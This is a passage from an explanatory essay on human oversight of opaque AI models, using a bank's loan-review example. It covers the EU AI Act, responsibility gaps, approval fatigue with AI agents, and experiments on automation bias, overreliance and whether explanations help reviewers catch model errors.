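Telling someone about automation bias may do little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can add a warning to its credit software, but the bank decides whether an officer has two minutes or 20 for each application. Article 26 might cover this under "necessary support", though it sets no minimum time.

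The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities. A second check makes sense here because a reviewer can compare two photographs without knowing how the software matched them. A reviewer has no comparable way to check an estimate that an applicant's risk is 15 percent.

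The EU has postponed these duties. The law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, is 2 December 2027. For systems that are part of other products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies.

The same amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people working with AI on their behalf had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU made this change partly because of the burden on smaller companies. The stricter requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains in Article 26, but until December 2027 the GDPR is the main constraint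 on a bank that wants to use its network on loan applications.

### Does an overseer excuse a bad model?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws like these can make matters worse. In 2022 he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the overseer provides reassurance but little protection. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues quote his conclusion that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

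Suppose the bank learns that its network wrongly refuses 300 of every 10,000 applicants. Without a reviewer, the bank would be under pressure to improve the network or stop using it. If loan officers review the decisions, the bank can tell its regulator that they will catch the mistakes. If they catch 60, then 240 people are still wrongly refused, and the bank has less reason to fix the network.

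This objection is serious when oversight is required without checking that it works, but weaker when an organisation has tested the oversight. Sterz and colleagues report that Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. A defender of trained overseers can accept that condition, and the case for them then depends on how well reviewers do in experiments.

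Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use with greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase makes sense in robotics, where an operator receives information from a machine's sensors and sends instructions back to its motors. A lending decision has no such loop, because the result goes to the applicant. People who ask a colleague to "keep me in the loop" usually want only to be informed. A bank could therefore claim to have a human in the loop when an officer only receives a copy of each refusal.

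They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports it. That is a better test than whether a person appears in the process. But their paper is an argument about language, and they haven't measured how often companies mislead people in this way. They propose surveys and observation of reviewers at work to find out what the reviewers do.

### Who answers for the mistake?

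Defenders of oversight also value the overseer because there is someone to hold responsible. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They summarise their theory as a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

This is a problem when the model is opaque. Suppose the network overstated the woman's risk because of a coincidence in her transaction history, and nothing in the file would have alerted a careful officer. The officer could have approved the loan, but she couldn't have known that she should. By this definition, she isn't responsible for the mistake, even though she signed the letter. The engineers may not be responsible either, since they couldn't have foreseen it.

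Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose behaviour their makers can't predict. If an organisation fills the gap by blaming whoever was nearest, that person becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

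The Uber crash shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. The safety driver should have been watching the road, but the EDPS recounts that US investigators found Uber's design didn't do enough to make sure she was. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

The gap is smaller if we look beyond the single decision. Sterz and colleagues accept that several people can be responsible for the same risk. The bank's managers chose the network, saw its error rates and decided how long officers would have for each file. If they knew that the network made errors nobody could detect, they knew enough to be responsible for using it. The EDPS similarly recommends asking why an organisation's procedures let a mistake through before asking why the operator failed to stop it.

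This answer helps the woman, who can hold the bank to account. But it weakens one argument for having a loan officer review applications, because the managers would be just as responsible if nobody had reviewed hers. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

### Agents that act faster than people can review

So far the officer has had one score to review for each applicant. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, gives her far more to check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce plans, actions and results faster than people can meaningfully review them.

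Suppose the bank uses an agent that takes 600 steps an hour to collect documents, contact employers and prepare loan decisions. If the officer needs 30 seconds to check each step, she needs five hours to review one hour of the agent's work. To keep up, she would have to check each step in six seconds.

She can't wait for the finished loan file either, because some steps do harm before then. The agent might delete a record or send a customer's bank statements to the wrong employer. Many agents therefore ask for permission as they go. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, where people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. They also cite research in which experienced programmers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

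Mitchell and colleagues think that overseeing agents also makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. One is that operators of automated systems rarely do the work themselves, so they lose the skills they need when the system fails. Another is that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge thought the operator could at most judge whether the system's decisions were acceptable, and could not check in real time whether it was following its rules correctly.

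Losing skill is a particular problem for the trained overseer, because she relies on her expertise to manage without an explanation. A loan officer who spends five years approving an AI agent's files may become less able to assess a borrower herself, and a new officer may never learn. Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is early and comes from programming and essay writing, so it is uncertain how quickly loan officers or doctors would lose their skills.

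They propose that developers make agents pause at important points and present information in a form that helps people regain their grasp of the situation. Employers should rotate staff, preserve their skills and train them to recognise fatigue. To preserve skills, for instance, the bank could have officers decide one application in ten without the agent's help. All of this takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using an agent.

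The bank could also limit approvals to the steps that matter most. If only 20 of the 600 steps each hour needed approval, the officer would have three minutes for each. But somebody has to choose those steps in advance, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do.

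## Can people catch the errors of a model they cannot explain?

A loan officer who reviews an opaque model's outputs will catch some of its errors, but she will also sometimes overrule it when it is right. Whether her review helps the bank depends on how often she does each. Researchers have measured this in studies of heart sounds, mammograms, job applications and hotel reviews, but rarely of loans.

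### How often a reviewer can afford to be wrong

As before, *a* is the share of a model's outputs that are right, and *c* is the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects. If she also overturns a share *w* of its correct outputs, the earlier formula for yes-or-no decisions becomes:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The model alone would be right with probability *a*, so review helps only if

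(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*

The left side is the errors she removes and the right side is the errors she adds, so more than half of her overrides have to be right to reduce the total number of errors. The table assumes that she corrects half of the model's errors.

| Model's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors she corrects | Share of correct outputs she can overturn and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|
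| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

With the 99 percent model, she can wrongly overturn only 5 of the 990 correct outputs. A better model leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly overturn, so a reviewer who used to help may start to do harm even if she is as good at her job as before.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose a radiologist finds 5 cancers that a model missed but also calls back 40 healthy women. She has made the results less accurate, but if missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, her review does more good than harm.

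### A heart-sound program that got steadily worse

For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors. The researchers told them the AI had been 96 percent accurate in tests, but edited its recommendations to make them less accurate with each block of ten recordings.

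| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Above the AI's, below unaided |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI's, below unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. The unaided results come from these first answers, which didn't become significantly less accurate over the four blocks.

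In block 4 every recommendation was wrong, so the participants' accuracy equals *c*. They corrected 58 percent of the errors, but they would have done better without the AI. In block 1 the AI made only one error, and the participants did worse than the AI alone. The formula implies that they overturned about 21 percent of the AI's correct recommendations if every participant caught the error, and nearly 10 percent if none did.

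In the last block, the pictures of the heart sounds didn't match the audio, yet only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Having people judge before seeing the AI's answer didn't help, although the EDPS and others recommend it and the researchers had expected it to work. In block 4, the final accuracy of participants who judged first was 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference is about one recording in ten between two groups of 24, so it's weak evidence that judging first does harm.

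Some of the participants' deference was reasonable, given what they had heard about the AI. Suppose a doctor who is right 75 percent of the time by herself disagrees with an AI that she believes is 96 percent accurate. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that the AI is right and she is wrong is 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03. The AI is therefore right in eight out of nine disagreements, and she should usually change her answer.

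She would be wrong to keep believing the 96 percent. She would disagree with the AI on about 3 recordings in ten if it were 90 percent accurate, and on 7 or 8 if it were always wrong. The participants could have noticed a change like this, but Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that many blamed themselves. Their confidence in their first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before.

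Hospitals and developers are better placed to notice a decline, because they can compare results across many doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a commercial sepsis-prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have worked out these figures.

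### Do experts resist wrong advice?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

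| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share of the AI's errors that the least experienced did, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and they still got most of those cases wrong.

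The suggestions were right for 70 percent of the 40 mammograms. By the formula, the inexperienced group got about 62 percent right and the very experienced group about 71 percent, so only the very experienced group did better than the suggestions alone. If an AI were right 95 percent of the time and the very experienced group behaved the same way, they would get about 80 percent right, which is much worse than the AI alone. They might trust a better AI more, but then they would probably also miss more of its errors.

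These percentages compare ratings made with right and wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without AI. Two smaller studies compared readers with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63 percent of the time without the AI and 23 percent with it. The very experienced readers gave that rating 63 percent of the time in both cases.

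The other study, which Sánchez reviews, tested ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service on cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. Both studies included far more errors than a hospital would normally see, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is in practice. The aneurysm result suggests that false alarms sometimes don't mislead experts at all. Experts can look at the marked spot and see that nothing is wrong, but when the AI misses something, they have no marked spot to check.

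### Overruling advice that was right

People also ignore good advice. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge from job applications whether candidates' maths ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it before judging the 32 applications that counted.

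| Help | AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did worse with the better AI than with the weaker one. The gap in simple accuracy is one percentage point, which could easily be chance. It reaches borderline significance only on a score that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions also praised the better AI more warmly, so the AI's accuracy figure may not be what changed the recruiters' behaviour.

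The larger gap is between the recruiters' accuracy and their AI's. As Collins says, recruiters with the better AI were 74 percent accurate, while the AI alone was 85 percent accurate. Those with the perfect AI knew that its recommendations were right more than 99 percent of the time, and they still got 15 percent of the applications wrong. Here *w* was 15 percent, and the recruiters could not offset it by catching the AI's errors because it made none.

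Doctors have also not followed correct AI advice on a subject they know well. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, gave five cardiologists 200 heart ultrasounds, half from patients with a severely narrowed valve. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases, along with 18 moderate ones. The cardiologists identified 79 percent of the severe cases without the AI and 84 percent with it, an improvement that could be due to chance. The researchers, some of whom developed the AI, see the result as a reason to work on doctors' trust.

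In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't establish why the physicians with access to GPT-4 scored so far below the model alone.

The experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) doesn't show that people ignore a much better adviser, though Buijsman also cites it as evidence that they do. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was 86 percent accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Without explanations, people's first answers were right 55.5 percent of the time, more often than the AI's, and their final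 answers were right 53.9 percent of the time.

The result is still useful because it shows how poorly people distinguish good advice from bad. They switched answers 30 percent of the time when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and 28 percent of the time when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Urging them to trust the AI more would probably have raised both figures.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two ways people can lose accuracy when they use a model. They can follow it too often or too seldom overall, or they can follow it in the wrong cases. A bank can address the first problem by telling officers how accurate the model is, but this may have little effect. In a study by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman cites, people agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the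 time when told it was 60 percent accurate.

### Where people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it measured the differences between groups in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

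The average hides a large difference between tasks. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
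| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People raised accuracy on the birds from 73 to 90 percent, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors, and more if they also overturned some correct answers. Human review can therefore work very well, but in this case people were better than the AI at the task to begin with. Banks and hospitals usually adopt a model because it is better than their staff. The experiments also predate today's models, which are better than people at more tasks.

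Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does. They did better when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain (*g* = 0.19) could be due to chance.

Field trials show that AI can help doctors in ordinary practice. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44 percent less reading work. Slightly fewer women in that group had a cancer appear between screenings, so the readers don't seem to have missed dangerous tumours more often. But the trial had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists improve on the AI's own readings.

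### What training and practice add

AI's errors can still mislead people who have been trained in its weaknesses. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Researchers then gave some of them language-model advice with serious errors in three of six cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than those who got unaltered advice. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

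Professional experience has mixed effects. Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters gained about 3 percentage points from the weaker AI, while inexperienced ones gained almost nothing. With the perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained 11 points and the inexperienced ones 17. The experienced recruiters were more willing to overrule the AI, which raises *c* when they know better than the AI and *w* when they don't.

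Practice with feedback looks more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, people judged 30 cases in one session without practising and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.17), though both estimates are compatible with zero. No experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the tasks with feedback may have been easier to learn.

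The bank would struggle to give its officers this kind of practice, because defaults take months to appear and nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Training on old loans would avoid the wait, but officers still wouldn't find out about the refused applicants.

Officers may also get worse with time. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, in which a camera searches the bowel for growths that can become cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. Other changes might explain the drop, but we would expect one if doctors lose skills they stop using.

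### Is opacity to blame?

Reviewers might miss errors because the model is opaque, because they stop paying attention, or because they have no independent evidence to check it against. Each cause needs a different remedy, but most of these experiments can't show which causes were responsible.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without a written explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference well within chance. This is some evidence against opacity being the main reason people miss errors, but it isn't a full test, because a written explanation may not let people follow what the model did. Sánchez mentions another experiment, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an "AI" or a "human expert", and it lowered their accuracy about equally. Physicians evidently defer to bad advice from humans too, although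 they can't directly observe a colleague's reasoning either.

Lost vigilance may plausibly explain the cancers that the breast-screening readers missed only when they had an AI. It fits some of the other results less well. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about as long on each application with the better AI as other recruiters did with no AI, whereas the weaker AI made people slow down. In the heart-sound experiment, half the participants had already listened and answered before they saw the AI's recommendation, so inattention can't explain why they then abandoned correct answers. Vigilance probably matters more at work than in experiments, because a loan officer may go for weeks without seeing an error.

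A lack of independent evidence explains more of the results. The calculation about the doctor and the AI applies to any reviewer who is less accurate than the model, has the same information and makes unrelated errors. When she disagrees with the model, the model is more likely to be right, so she should never overrule it and her review adds nothing. To improve on the model, she needs evidence it lacked, like the contract for a new job. If the model is right in 95 percent of similar cases, that evidence has to be strong enough to outweigh odds of 19 to 1.

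This fits the finding that people could identify the birds for themselves but did little better than chance on the hotel reviews. It also fits the Swedish trial, since a radiologist can look at a suspicious spot and judge it for herself. But people don't always use the evidence they have. Buijsman cites experiments by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice that contradicted both their own assessment and the information in front of them.

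### An experiment on opacity alone

To isolate the effect of opacity, researchers would have to vary how much of a model reviewers can see without changing the model itself. They could use a credit score that adds up points for a dozen criteria, as SCHUFA's new one does. Half of the loan officers would see the points for each criterion, and the other half would see only the recommendation to lend or refuse. Both groups would get the same recommendations, so the model would be equally accurate for both but opaque only to the second.

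Within each half, the researchers would give some officers an extra document that the model didn't use, such as an employment contract. They would plant some errors that show up in the points, such as one overdraft counted twice, and others that officers could catch only with that document. They would also plant a few blunders that anyone who opened the file would see, such as an income of £300,000 for a part-time cleaner. A separate group would decide without the model, to show how well officers do alone.

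If opacity is the main problem, officers who see the points should fix more errors without overturning more correct recommendations. If the main problem is a lack of evidence, the contract should help officers whether or not they see the points. If officers miss even the obvious blunders, they aren't paying attention, and neither the points nor the contract will help much.

The experiment would need many officers, because a good model makes few errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in *c* from 40 to 50 percent, researchers need about 390 errors in each group they compare. If the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, an officer who reviews 200 files sees only 10 errors, so each group needs at least 39 officers. At two minutes a file, each officer would work for nearly seven hours. Researchers can cut most of that time by making the model wrong in a third of the files, but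 officers who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert.

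## Do explanations improve decisions and trust?

The bank could show its loan officers a post-hoc explanation with every estimate, hoping they would catch more of the network's errors. An officer who sees "overdrafts 5.5, income 3.5" next to a risk of 15 percent might trust the network more, follow it more often, or get better at telling its good estimates from its bad ones, and any of these effects can occur without the others.

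### More trust, more agreement or better judgment

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. An officer may distrust the network and still follow it because she has forty files to finish. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a language model to answer questions about scholarly papers. When the interface matched each claim the model made to its evidence, people said they trusted the model less, but their reliance on it didn't fall detectably.

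Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with the model's chance of being right. To see whether an explanation calibrates trust, researchers have to look separately at cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. For example, an officer who makes yes-or-no decisions with one of two models could get an explanation that only persuades her or one that helps her judge whether the model is right.

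| What the officer sees | Follows right outputs | Follows wrong outputs | Her accuracy with a 90% accurate model | Her accuracy with a 50% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 80% | 60% | 76% | 60% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 70% | 84% | 60% |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 30% | 88% | 80% |

The persuasive explanation makes her agree with the model 10 points more often, whether or not the model is right. With the model that is right 90 percent of the time, this raises her accuracy by 8 points, although she has learned nothing about when the model fails. The bank's decisions would be even more accurate if it used the model without her.

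Explanations can improve accuracy in a trial just by making people more likely to follow the AI's advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot in which the advice was always correct, so any explanation that increased agreement with it would have improved accuracy.

### Explanations that raised acceptance of wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this problem in earlier research. In one study of loan defaults, on a scale where people alone scored 0 and the model scored 1, people who saw the model's explanations scored 0.68. They did better than people alone, but a lender would have done better to use the model alone.

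Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, an estimate of the chance that the answer was right. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer.

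On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 percent accurate and the AI alone was 84 percent accurate. Together they reached 89 percent when people saw the AI's confidence figure and 88 percent when they also saw highlighting, so the explanations did not improve accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, since people rejected wrong answers more often when they saw an explanation. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot.

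Clinicians have done no better with explanations of a biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right about 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps of the X-ray areas that influenced the model most. The researchers also built biased models, including one that gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps didn't restore it, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

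Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023). Each doctor saw some patients without advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI's suggested dose, and some with the AI's dose and a list of the factors behind it. The AI's suggestion shifted the amount of fluid doctors prescribed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and 85 with it. Nobody knows the correct doses for such patients, so the experiment measured how much the AI influenced doctors, not whether that influence was good for patients. Several doctors commented that the listed factors didn't seem physiologically plausible.

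*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which heatmaps also added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The neurosurgeons were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent with an AI and 88.5 percent with an AI and heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps could be due to chance.

An average effect near zero may hide helpful and harmful effects that cancel out. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with these attitudes made that mistake more often. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not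 the attitudes, so the evidence that the attitudes caused the mistakes is weaker.

### Mazes, puzzles and the cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tests the hypothesis that people ignore an explanation when checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted, and the route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

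The highlighted route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Checking whether the route crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for the exit of a large maze, but it saves little work in a small one, which is easy to solve without help.

Writing the same route as a list of directions didn't help, probably because people had to trace each step through the maze themselves. In a small follow-up, the researchers turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

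People also checked more when a correct answer was worth more to them, accepting fewer wrong suggestions when each solved maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If an AI errs one time in five, a check that always leads to the right answer is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. If the AI errs one time in a hundred, the same check is worth half a cent at the higher rate. A loan officer therefore has less reason to read the explanations of a better model, unless they are very quick to check or a single error matters a great deal to her.

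Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. They tested designs that interrupt this habit, for example by making people wait before seeing the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that these designs reduced acceptance of right advice as well as wrong advice.

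Buijsman cites an experiment by de Jong and colleagues (2025) with partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning for the reader to fill in. Overreliance fell and performance improved. He groups it with the maze studies because both used explanations designed for the task, which made the AI easier to check.

Explanations may also protect people when a model gets worse. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both. In Buijsman's account, people solved reasoning puzzles, and those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more than those who saw explanations. They kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped, and those who had relied on it most did worst. The instructions probably helped because people could use them to work on the puzzles themselves. A description of the chatbot's inner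 workings might not have helped.

### An explanation that lets people verify the answer

Most of these results fit the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation made this possible and by whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

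| | Better together | Not better together |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation let people verify the answer | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation didn't | 3 | 21 |

In the 3 exceptions, people also did better together with the AI when they saw only its answers and confidence, so the explanations may not have helped.

Fok and Weld's example of an explanation that works is a maze with the route highlighted. Finding a route may take a long search, but checking one only requires following the line. They compare this with a type of problem in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. For example, colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match may take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once.

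Highlighted words in a review don't show whether the AI labelled it correctly. Suppose a review praises a beer's colour in the first sentence and calls the beer undrinkable in the last. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reader can't tell that the label is wrong without reading to the end, which is the task the AI was meant to help with. She may even stop early because the highlighted sentence seems to settle the matter.

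The loan officer's SHAP explanation has the same weakness. The contributions of income and overdrafts, plus the average risk of 6 percent, add up to the network's estimate whether it is right or wrong, so the sum can't reveal an error. A list of the overdrafts with their dates would be more useful, because the officer could check it against the account and find that one overdraft belonged to another customer. She still couldn't check the estimate itself, because nobody can look up whether the woman will default next year.

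On this account, an explanation can help someone decide even if it isn't faithful to how the AI reached its answer. The route through the maze would be just as useful if the AI had guessed the exit and a separate program had drawn the route afterwards. Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations therefore matters less for a reviewer who can check the answer. It still matters to a developer looking for faults in the model, or to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

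The table is less decisive than it looks. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. The five successes involved mazes and question-answering tasks, where an answer can be checked on the spot. Lending, sentencing and most medical decisions can't be checked that way, and Fok and Weld doubt that any explanation could make most tasks easy to verify.

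Their account also explains only part of what happened with the biased X-ray models. A heatmap centred on bones is a good reason to ignore the model, but it doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia. Clinicians who understood the heatmap could have relied on their own judgment and been right 73 percent of the time. The clinicians in the study did much worse, so many either didn't recognise the warning or didn't act on it. Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

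### Fluent reasons from language models

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible 200 answers to common-sense questions were. The ratings shifted when people read a language model's argument for or against an answer, even though people are usually considered the experts on such questions.

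*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not verify a model's answers. Post-hoc explanations and reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) made people accept more of the answers, whether or not they were right. Only "dual" explanations, which present arguments on both sides, made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for a strict version of Fok and Weld's account, because people apparently judged better without being able to verify anything. When readers can compare rival arguments, a weak argument for an answer may be some evidence against it.

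In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, but acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. People's accuracy didn't improve, and the persuasive explanations made them slower.

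A fluent explanation can also lead people to neglect the knowledge that makes them worth consulting. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had a relevant fact, a measure of personality fit, and were told that the AI didn't have it. They agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when they saw only its answer and 81.7 percent when they also saw extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect. Similarly, the loan officer who has the woman's new employment contract might give it less weight than it deserves if the network's estimate came with three well-written paragraphs about overdrafts.

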